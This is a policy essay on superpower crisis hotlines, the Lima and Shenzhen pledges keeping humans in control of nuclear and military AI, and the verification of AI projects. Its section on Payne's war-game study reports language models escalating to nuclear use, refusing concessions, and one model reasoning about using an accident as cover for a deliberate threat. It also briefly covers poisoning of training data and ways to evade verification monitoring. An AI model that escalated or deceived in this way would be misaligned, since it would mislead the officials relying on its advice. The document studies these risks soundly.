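After the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani 2013) reports that one of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process. At one point, Kennedy's advisers had contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what the Soviets wanted, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020).

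The economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor had proposed a direct line in 1958, but negotiations made no progress until the crisis frightened both governments. They signed an agreement in June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August. Its designers chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because they feared that telephone calls would invite hasty decisions, outbursts and mistranslation. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*.

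### Twenty messages in six days

The line was first used seriously in June 1967, when Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States supported Israel, and neither superpower wanted its friends to drag it into a war with the other. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages in six days, according to the Office of the Historian's *217. Editorial Note*. Simon and Simon (2017) go through the messages one by one in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*.

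Neither side used the hotline in the three weeks before the 1967 Six-Day War, when they could still have tried to prevent it. On 28 May, Johnson asked Kosygin through ordinary channels to act in parallel with him, but got no answer. Kosygin first used the hotline on 5 June, after the fighting had started, to ask Washington to put pressure on Israel. Johnson replied that the United States would "exercise all our influence to bring hostilities to an end", according to the published text of his message.

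Simon and Simon suspect that Moscow had drafted its message before the war began, to gain time for its allies. The text was vague and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline machine earlier and asked how it worked. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and Simon acknowledge that Moscow may not have known how far the war had spread.

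On 6 June the hotline could carry messages quickly, but the Soviet government was slow to send one. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, settled its position by about three in the morning, but Kosygin's message did not leave Moscow until ten hours later. By the time Johnson's reply arrived, the two countries' ambassadors at the United Nations had already begun negotiating, so the American ambassador had to tell his Soviet colleague what it contained.

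That reply did have one useful effect. Egypt had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack, and Soviet newspapers had repeated the charge. American diplomats had complained, to little effect. Johnson told Kosygin to check his facts, since the Soviet navy knew where the American carriers were. Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed the American account, and the Soviet press dropped the charge. This was probably the clearest success of the exchange, and it depended on Moscow being able to check Johnson's claim for itself. However, Kosygin never told Johnson the result, and American officials went on rebutting the accusation for days.

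On 8 June Israeli forces attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American aircraft were about to fly towards the war zone to investigate, and Soviet commanders could easily have mistaken them for the start of an intervention. Johnson used the hotline to explain the flights to Kosygin. Kosygin, who had not heard about the attack, passed the information on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. The hotline was meant for explaining this kind of military movement, though no one can know how Soviet forces would have reacted without the message.

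Two days later, as Israeli troops advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union would take all necessary actions, "including military", if they did not stop. Johnson made no threats in his replies, but he also moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The two men exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire and did not mean to take Damascus. He also asked Kosygin to contact the Syrians, since the United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, and Kosygin did.

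The fighting stopped that day. Johnson later told Kosygin that the hotline had helped. Simon and Simon agree only in part, giving most of the credit for the outcome on 10 June to level-headed Americans. Miller adds that Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop anyway. Each leader learned from the messages what the other was doing, but no one can show that the messages ended the war or prevented a larger one.

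### Why the peace proves so little

Later leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger wrote that he and an aide sent a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow. President Jimmy Carter claimed he sent his toughest message as president over the line, after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The superpowers also used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, but that crisis still became very dangerous, and the United States put its forces on a higher nuclear alert when Moscow threatened to intervene.

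Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which either superpower used the hotline during the Cold War. None ended in war between them, but this is only weak evidence that the hotline helped, because they might have avoided war anyway. Suppose each episode had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war without a hotline and a 5 per cent chance with one. The chance of avoiding war in all 11 would then have been 31 per cent without a hotline and 57 per cent with one. So even if the hotline halved the danger, a peaceful outcome would be less than twice as likely as if it did nothing.

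The episodes are also a biased sample. Leaders use a hotline when they already want to keep a conflict limited, so their caution gets credited to the hotline. A nuclear war would also have left few historians to study the crisis that led to it, so the record favors crises that ended without one.

### Routine contact between navies

Under the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, the American and Soviet navies dealt with smaller dangers before they reached a president. Their warships had been shadowing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns at the other side's ships. Officers from both navies met each year to review complaints, including in the early 1980s, when relations were very poor.

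These officers had a professional interest in not losing ships, and they could discuss a dangerous manoeuvre without settling their dispute over Afghanistan. This kind of agreement is also easier to evaluate than a hotline, because encounters at sea are common and navies can count the dangerous ones. It was not designed to prevent a planned attack and would not have helped much against one.

### The calls Beijing did not take

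The United States and China signed a similar agreement on maritime consultations in 1998, and they have more hotlines. They added video to the defence line in 2015 and opened a line for cybercrime in 2016. The table shows what happened when Americans tried to use such channels in a crisis. It draws on *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), except for the 2009 incident, which comes from Fortune (2023).

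| Incident | American attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: the US accidentally bombs China's embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton calls President Jiang Zemin | Jiang refuses the call for several days |
| 2001: a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide | The US ambassador calls the foreign ministry | The ministry answers after 12 hours |
| 2009: Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | US officials telephone | The phone rings unanswered; the two militaries talk about 24 hours later |
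| 2020: Beijing fears a US attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley uses the defence line | His counterpart takes the call |
| August 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin try to reach their counterparts | Neither gets through |
| February 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin uses the defence line | The defence minister refuses the call |

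China may be easier to reach than this list suggests. The Pentagon complains publicly when China refuses a call, while a successful call can stay secret. Milley's 2020 call became public only the following year. The United States also expected more than the agreements justified. According to Fortune, the pact behind the defence line gives the other side 48 hours or more to respond, so China could leave a call unanswered for a day without breaking it.

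Slow communication was not always the main problem. After the 2001 collision, which killed the Chinese pilot, the American crew landed on a Chinese island and China detained them. The Atlantic Council explains that Jiang could not appear to back down unless Washington gave him a way to save face. President George W. Bush's statement of regret, which fell short of an apology, opened the way to a settlement. Even if the American ambassador had got through sooner, the United States would still have needed to offer Jiang a way to save face.

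Besides missing calls after Pelosi's visit, China cancelled talks between senior commanders, between defence policy officials, and between the naval officers who discuss safety at sea. Soviet and American officers had kept meeting when relations were bad, whereas Beijing stopped its meetings for that reason. They were still suspended six months later, when the balloon crossed the United States. The Chinese defence ministry said it refused Austin's call because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

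Biden and Xi agreed to resume military talks in November 2023, and their defence chiefs spoke the following April (Robertson 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). By November 2024 China's defence minister was again declining to meet his US counterpart. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called this the first breakdown in the talks in a year.

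### Seat belts for speeders

Chinese officials behave this way partly because they want American ships and aircraft to stop their regular patrols close to China. According to Freeman and McFarland, Chinese officials believe a hotline or a code of conduct would make the patrols safer and more legitimate, so the Americans would patrol more boldly.

Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, came close to making this argument publicly at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023. He observed that the dangerous encounters all took place near China, and said the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

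The United States replies that its forces are operating where international law gives every country a right to be. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, made this argument in 2023. In remarks carried by the 315th Airlift Wing, an American air force unit, he blamed the danger on Chinese pilots. He counted nearly 300 coercive and risky intercepts of American, allied and partner aircraft in two years, and described a Chinese fighter crossing 100 yards in front of an American plane.

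The seat-belt argument is weak as a claim about safety. If a hotline halved the chance that an encounter led to fighting, American patrols would have to more than double before the total danger rose. There is little sign that patrols depend on hotlines. China suspended the military talks for many months of Ratner's two-year period, and American aircraft evidently kept flying.

But Beijing may care more about stopping US patrols than about making each one safer. If so, some danger is useful to China because it gives Washington a reason to stay away, and a hotline that made the patrols safer would reduce China's leverage. Ratner's appeal to international law does not address this possibility. Freeman and McFarland also cite Chinese writing that describes a crisis as an opportunity to show resolve and gain a bargaining advantage, which is another reason for Beijing not to calm a crisis too quickly.

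The argument applies only partly to AI. Chinese laboratories can lose control of an AI agent too, so both countries are taking risks and both could benefit from a warning, which may be why Beijing accepted the AI incident channel so readily. Beijing could still come to see alerts as a way for the leading country to take risks with less danger to itself, especially if most of the alerts came from Washington.

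### The military lines in late 2026

The US and Chinese militaries have had more contact over the past year. In November 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced new communication channels after meeting his Chinese counterpart. Freeman and McFarland call this announcement a ritual. In Canada in September 2026, the commander of China's Eastern Theatre, which faces Taiwan, held his first bilateral meeting with the head of US forces in the Pacific, according to the Chinese news site China.com.

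A US-China working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The officials discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). It was the group's fourth meeting, as Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) noted. If this is the group that the two countries set up in 2020, it has met only four times in six years, although the United States calls the talks annual.

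Naval and air officers then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen. They reviewed how well both sides had followed the 2014 rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and discussed topics for 2027, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September is taking longer. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profil relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks, which negotiators were trying to finish before the Shenzhen summit. This time the delay apparently came from Washington rather than Beijing. By early December neither government had announced a signature.

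These meetings are welcome, but they do not show that anyone in Beijing would answer a hotline call in a crisis. Freeman and McFarland find that China often negotiates new channels after a crisis to repair relations, then leaves them unused in the next one. Egilsson (2003) argues in *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* that governments in general have, since 1962, increasingly valued hotlines more for prestige than for their use in a crisis.

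### Who answers, and why

Leaders seem most likely to use a hotline when both sides fear the same war. In 1967 both superpowers worried that their allies would pull them into a fight. In 2020 Beijing thought an American attack might be close, so it had good reason to listen when Milley said that none was coming. The balloon embarrassed China, but hardly anyone expected it to start a war, and Beijing risked little by refusing Austin's call. If so, the unanswered calls are less alarming than they look, because Beijing might well answer when the danger is greatest. However, the evidence for this on the Chinese side is mostly one call.

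Someone with the authority to speak must also be available. Kosygin could trade six messages in three hours on 10 June because the Politburo was in session, whereas on 6 June his colleagues had gone to bed. In China, junior officials who talk to a foreign government risk accusations of foreign influence. Freeman and McFarland explain that nobody therefore wants to speak until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* warns that American leaders may misread such delays.

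As a remedy, Freeman and McFarland favour a text line, suggested by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl, on which a duty officer can confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. The sender would at least know that a broken cable was not the reason for the silence.

There is less evidence that practice makes hotlines work in a crisis than advocates of early talks might hope. The Soviet and American leaders had never used their hotline in a crisis before 5 June 1967, yet it was useful within two days. American and Chinese officials had been negotiating and testing channels for 25 years when Austin's call failed. Practice probably helps the people who handle small incidents, as it helped the Soviet and American navies after 1972, but it does not make a leader want to talk.

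If one side feared it was losing the AI race, practice would be the easiest of these conditions to preserve, provided neither government suspended the meetings because of disputes over chip controls or Taiwan. Officials would probably have less authority to speak for their government, since a Chinese leader who thought the country's survival depended on AI would want to approve every word about it. A ten-hour wait was merely awkward in 1967, but it could be disastrous with an AI agent loose in an air-defence network. The side that was behind might also have more to hide. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China's military weakness already makes it less open than the United States in managing crises, and a growing gap in AI would add to the problem.

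The shared wish to avoid war would last longest after an accident, and would be least reliable once the government losing the AI race began to think war might be better than defeat. The closest precedent for the second case is 10 June 1967, when Moscow's allies were losing quickly and Kosygin used the hotline to threaten force. He calmed down when he heard that Israel was about to stop. A Chinese leader who sent a similar ultimatum about an American AI project would want the project to stop and a way to check that it had. Washington could offer both over a hotline within minutes, but someone there would have to be willing to make the offer.

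## What the promise of human control over nuclear use changes

A hotline cannot help if software can launch nuclear weapons before anyone has time to call. Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The promise requires little sacrifice and covers only the last step of a long process, but it may be the easiest of the proposed measures for a frightened government to keep.

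### What Biden and Xi agreed in Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but its meaning comes from the sentences on either side of it, one about the risks of AI systems and the other about developing military AI in "a prudent and responsible manner".

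China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of its own. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same words about nuclear weapons, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it, and it omits both military AI and the risks of AI systems. Less than four hours later, the ministry's spokesperson added both points, and the word "affirmed", in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The plainest wording is in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), where humans "instead of AI" are to control the decision.

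These differences are small, and every version contains the nuclear promise. Beijing may have cared less about the wider commitment on military AI, or its first account may simply have been shorter.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. He did not believe that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House transcript, but he worried about the long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on almost nothing about either technology. "You need to start somewhere," he said. When a reporter noted that China had recently refused to join a similar declaration at a summit in Seoul, Sullivan left it to Beijing to explain what had changed. He also admitted he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

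### Earlier promises and a vote at the United Nations

The United States, Britain and France had already made a broader promise in 2022. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warnings and advice that reach a leader, which the Lima sentence does not mention. The American Nuclear Posture Review of that year made much the same commitment, and the British defence ministry promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control whatever AI it used.

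In 2025 Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico sponsored a UN General Assembly draft that went further. The final resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command, control and communications system. It also urges nuclear states to publish doctrines stating that AI in these systems will not by itself start a decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution is not legally binding.

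The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

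Some governments that had promised human control voted against a demand for it. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives their reasons. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. China's reasoning was similar, while Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The three Western governments' votes did not quite contradict their promises, since a person can be involved in a warning system that also uses AI. But the votes suggest that the nuclear powers will readily promise to have a human make the final decision, while resisting limits on how they use AI in the steps before it.

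### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The agreement that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is hard to tell how much more. In one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would violate the first version, but perhaps not the other two.

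"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". An officer who approves a list of 200 targets in a minute is involved in the decision but has not really made it.

The evidence for the agreement is Bessent's statement in an interview, and the report of that interview quotes neither a text nor a Chinese official. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. It is therefore unclear whether Beijing would describe it as Bessent did. The American position at UN talks on autonomous weapons that week also gives some reason for caution. Opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement reached there, which left open whether any future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

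On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain had voted against the UN resolution a year earlier, so its partners may ask whether the compact would apply to British nuclear command.

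### Where the human stands in a nuclear decision

A government that thinks it is under nuclear attack goes through several steps before it fires. The table shows them in simplified form.

| Step | What people and machines do | What AI might do | Covered by the Lima wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites and radars look for missile launches | Pick out a launch from background signals | No |
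| Warning | Officers decide whether the signals mean an attack | Estimate the chance that the attack is real | No |
| Assessment | Staff work out who is attacking, with what and where | Combine intelligence and predict the enemy's next move | No |
| Options | Commanders offer the leader possible responses | Draft the responses and rank them | No |
| Order | The leader decides, and crews receive the order | Make the decision or send the order | Yes for the decision, unclear for sending it |

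The most famous human intervention in this process came at the warning step. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. Petrov was not deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so a country could give his job to software today and still keep the Lima promise.

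AI may do badly at nuclear command. As RSIS explains, developers have little real data on which to train or test a system for this job, so a model that does well in simulations may fail in a crisis. An enemy could corrupt the training data so that the system ignored certain threats, and people might not notice until they needed the system. A machine's recommendation can also look more objective than a colleague's opinion, which tempts people under pressure to accept it.

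How much protection a human provides depends on how often they check the machine's warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, and that an officer who checks each alarm against independent evidence rejects 99 per cent of the false ones. A false alarm would then reach the leader as a confirmed attack about once in 1,000 years. If the officer trusted the machine without checking one time in five, this would happen about once in 48 years. The leader would make the final decision in both cases, as the Lima statement requires, but in the second case would be roughly 20 times as likely to make it on false information.

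A leader could also decide in advance that software should retaliate if an attack cut off the government, and then argue that a human had made the decision. Most people would probably say that this broke the promise, but the wording does not settle the question.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) provides some evidence about the advice that AI might give. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The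 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side made nuclear threats or preparations in every game. Claude reached tactical nuclear use, meaning limited nuclear strikes, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation randomly escalated an already extreme choice. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

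The result most relevant to an AI race is that GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use far more often in games with a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that it lost every game against the other models, and it reached tactical nuclear use in only 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it reached tactical nuclear use every time and won three-quarters of the games. A government that had tested such a model in scenarios without deadlines might think it cautious, then get very different advice after telling it that a rival would have superintelligence in six weeks. Payne warns, however, that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change.

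The program running the games also occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. In one case Claude reasoned that it could use its own accident as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. This kind of deception would make officials doubt a genuine message on the AI incident channel.

In a 2024 study that preceded Payne's, Rivera and colleagues had five older models run eight imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, in rare cases as far as using nuclear weapons. The newer models Payne tested still showed this tendency. Companies have since replaced the 2024 models several times and released stronger ones than Payne's, so neither study shows how the models of late 2026 would behave.

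The games may exaggerate it. Payne told the models that they were leaders, gave one of them a risk-tolerant character and scored them on territory, and every game had a winner. In the scenarios about a rising power and a declining one, the models always argued for acting before the balance shifted, which looks like the reasoning behind preventive war. But at least one of these scenarios told the player that the opportunity might not come again, so the model was partly repeating its instructions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a paper on the language of prompts, notes that Payne ran all his games in English, whereas Chinese officials would presumably consult a model in Chinese.

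More importantly, no official took part in Payne's games. A model that plays a president has nobody to overrule it, but a real president could ignore its advice, ask for gentler options or hear from a general who disagreed. Officials might also quote AI only when it supported what they already wanted to do. The games are a good reason not to assume that an AI adviser will be calm, but they don't show how often a person would take its advice and go to war. To find out how much the advice matters, researchers would need to give people the same crisis with and without it and compare their decisions.

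### A promise that nobody can check

The obvious objection to the Lima statement is that neither country can verify the other's compliance. Governments keep their nuclear command systems secret and isolated for good reason, and an inspector allowed inside would learn little from seeing an officer at a desk without also knowing what the software had shown the officer and whether the officer ever disagreed with it. Engineers could also change the software the day after the inspection.

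Secret cheating matters less for the promise of human control than for a limit on weapons. If China secretly kept missiles that a treaty banned, the United States would be worse off for having destroyed its own. But if China secretly let software control its missiles, the United States would gain nothing by doing the same, because a second unreliable system would only add to the danger. Each side normally has its own reasons to keep the promise, whatever the other does.

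Critics can use that argument to reach the opposite conclusion. If both governments wanted human control anyway, as Sullivan more or less admitted, they gave up nothing in Lima, so the promise does not prove anything about their intentions.

The promise may become harder to keep, though, because a government that feared a sudden strike on its leaders might want weapons that would retaliate without them. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggests that automated nuclear threats can be more believable precisely because they reduce human control. Suppose that automatic retaliation would lower the yearly chance of a strike on the leadership from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, but add a 0.5 per cent chance of a mistaken launch. If the two disasters were equally bad, automation would be foolish, because it would raise the combined risk from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. But if a rival's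 progress in AI had raised the chance of a strike to 3 per cent, and automation would cut that to 1 per cent, the government would be tempted to automate because the combined risk would fall from 3 to 1.5 per cent.

So racing pressure could make the promise harder to keep just when it was most needed. A government that adopted automatic retaliation to deter a rival would at least want to reveal it, since it deters only if the rival knows about it. Software that took over the work of warning officers without any announcement would be much harder to detect.

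Sullivan replied to the critics that the statement gives later talks a starting point, and there is some evidence for this. The UN resolution quotes the Lima wording and urges other countries to make similar declarations. Trump's administration, which had promised Sullivan nothing, announced a broader understanding with Xi two years later. Nobody has shown that the Lima statement led to the Shenzhen agreement, but the idea evidently survived a change of president, unlike most of Biden's AI policies.

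Two years after Lima, the two governments have not publicly explained what human control requires. RSIS lists the definitions of human control and oversight among the open questions. The governments could begin to define human control without exposing any secrets. Each could state, for example, that it would never treat an attack as confirmed on AI analysis alone, and that its warning officers would always have a second source of evidence, as Petrov had. The other side still could not verify this, but it would know what the promise meant, and officers could cite the statement if their superiors wanted to remove them from the process.

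### Little help against a deliberate attack

A president who orders missiles fired at a rival's data centres breaks neither the Lima promise, because the missiles are not nuclear, nor the Shenzhen promise, because a human gave the order. The promises, like a hotline, do not reduce what the attacker hopes to gain.

The Lima promise might make an attack slightly more attractive. In the earlier examples, attacking cost the attacker 20. Suppose that half of this came from a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that would cost 1,000. If firm human control by the rival halved that chance, the total cost would fall to 15. With a 30 per cent chance of success and a loss of 100 at stake, the attacker would then attack once it thought its rival had a 50 per cent chance of winning the race, instead of 67 per cent. This is a weak argument against human control, because an attacker could not be sure that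 the promise was real, and it would be perverse to keep a risk of accidental nuclear war to protect data centres.

The Shenzhen agreement could do more against a war that starts by mistake. In the "flash war" that Miles Brundage describes, automated systems would probably exchange cyberattacks or conventional fire long before anyone considered nuclear weapons, so a rule about nuclear decisions would apply very late. A rule that a human must approve any major military operation could interrupt the exchange much sooner. But the governments would have to decide whether a cyberattack counts as a major operation, and Bessent did not mention it.

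Human control would also matter after a deliberate attack had begun. Conventional missiles fired at a data centre can look like nuclear ones, and a government that already feared losing the race would be inclined to assume they were nuclear. If its officers had the time and authority to question the output of automated systems, its leader could wait to find out what the missiles were carrying before deciding how to respond.

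## Does openness about AI projects calm a rival or provoke it?

Keeping humans in charge of weapons gives leaders time to find out what a rival is doing. If the rival is open about its AI projects, they may already know. Chinese officials who could see that no American laboratory was close to superintelligence would have less reason to attack one. But if they visited a laboratory and found that it was very close, they would have more reason to attack, and they might also have learned during the visit how to disable it.

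### The case for letting rivals watch

In a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps bases her case for openness on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. When states cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack, they assume the worst and respond in kind. Kreps thinks uncertainty drives this spiral more than the capabilities themselves do.

She wants moderate transparency. Governments and competing companies could see test results, the scale of training runs and approximate computing use, while developers would keep their designs and training data secret. Energy readings and hardware audits would help check what the developers said.

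Kreps also favors moving quickly. She expects AGI to help governments foresee how a blockade or sanctions might escalate. If rivals ran such simulations to common standards, they might at least agree on where a crisis was heading. She fears that a slow approach could produce a patchwork of secret "almost-AGIs" that fail unpredictably.

The argument for openness is stronger than the argument for speed. Suppose the window lasts ten years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, or just under 10 per cent in total. If haste halved the window but tripled the yearly risk, the total would rise to 14 per cent. Miles Brundage believes haste raises the yearly risk because it leads developers to neglect safety. The volume's editors add that competitive pressure may make transparency less likely.

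Kreps concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma. If one state reveals its progress and the other does not, the open state may lose out, and China might decide that secrecy gives it an advantage. She therefore suggests small steps that each side can check before it takes the next.

### What governments could show, and how rivals could check it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared work is what its owner says it is and making sure that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, so inspectors could leave smaller research alone.

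The simplest fact for a country to share is how much computing capacity it has, and any government could publish that figure tomorrow. The figure would show the scale of the country's effort but not improvements in its algorithms, and a rival would have to take it on trust.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to check how the owner of a data centre uses its capacity. Power meters and other sensors give an estimate of how much computing the chips have done. The owner supplies a confidential record of the work, and a small group of computers that both sides trust repeats parts of the work to see whether the results match. If the sensors imply 100 units of computing and the record covers only 70, the owner must account for the other 30. The method is not ready, because researchers still need tests that can catch code and data designed to fool the repeat runs. Power readings also become useless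 if other power-hungry computing shares the building, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends data centres that do only AI work. It describes such a rule as feasible within one or two years.

Satellites are already good at spotting large construction projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* uses images as an independent check on permits and company statements. But images don't show what the chips inside a building are computing, and a finished site can be hard to recognise. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that imagery is probably good at tracking the construction of an undersea data centre, but that finding one afterwards would be much harder. A data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building would be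 easier to build than an undersea one, since its equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments.

Power use can expose some of these disguises. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a building that looks normal from above may still draw a suspicious amount of electricity. The paper cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. This is probably an undercount, but intelligence agencies could still examine that many sites one by one. Smaller sites are harder to identify, because there may be 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and large hospitals, hotels and cold-storage warehouses also draw steady power. Heat and network traffic provide further clues, as Scher and colleagues point out, but not proof.

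Records of chip ownership would show who had bought enough chips to train a large model. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them, but chips already sold are harder to find. The records would also miss rented computing, which lets a company in one country use chips in another. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese actors lawfully buy large volumes of advanced chips and use cloud computing to get around export controls.

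Inspectors could learn more by going inside. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. If someone has tampered with 20 of 1,000 racks, inspectors who examine 100 at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. The inspectors would not need to learn what any rack was computing, but they would still miss a building that nobody had told them about.

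Reliable monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. In one design, a device vetted by both sides intercepts the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work. Another design uses security features inside the chips, which would reveal the most but might require replacing existing chips and trusting whoever made the new ones. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both designs until researchers make substantial progress.

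A rival wants to know what a model can do, and test results come closest to showing this. American officials already test Chinese models after release, but those tests miss anything a laboratory has not released. A laboratory could share results for an unreleased model, but it might submit something weaker than its best. To rule this out, inspectors would have to confirm which model they were testing and how its developer had trained it, and the monitoring equipment they would need is still unfinished.

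The verification methods closest to being ready are the least technical. Governments could protect and reward employees who report violations, or let inspectors interview staff. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are ready to be set up, but cannot say how well they would work. A programme that catches violations at a careless company might miss those by a small, loyal team. On this evidence, a government can already judge the size of a rival's AI effort fairly well, but cannot reliably check what the computing power is used for.

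### When inspectors see too much

Some objections to inspection would remain even with better equipment. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that under any agreement to limit arms, inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that their own government would rather break the agreement and use the information to attack or to build more arms.

Their model sets out the first requirement as a condition. In simplified form, a state keeps the agreement if

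**(a + (1 − a) × d) × R ≥ a × G − k**

Here a is the chance that a secret arms programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that inspectors catch one that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and R is what the cheat loses when the agreement collapses. (The model assumes that the other side notices a success at once, so a appears on the left as well.)

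Suppose, for illustration, that a is 10 per cent, R is 20, G is 100 and k is 2. Inspectors then need at least a 33 per cent chance of catching a cheat. If the race is nearly over and success is worth twice as much, they need 89 per cent. If any inspection with more than a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat would also teach the visitors how to cripple the site, the two states could reach an agreement in the first case but not in the second. Racing pressure therefore raises the chance of detection that inspectors need, without making their visits any safer for the host.

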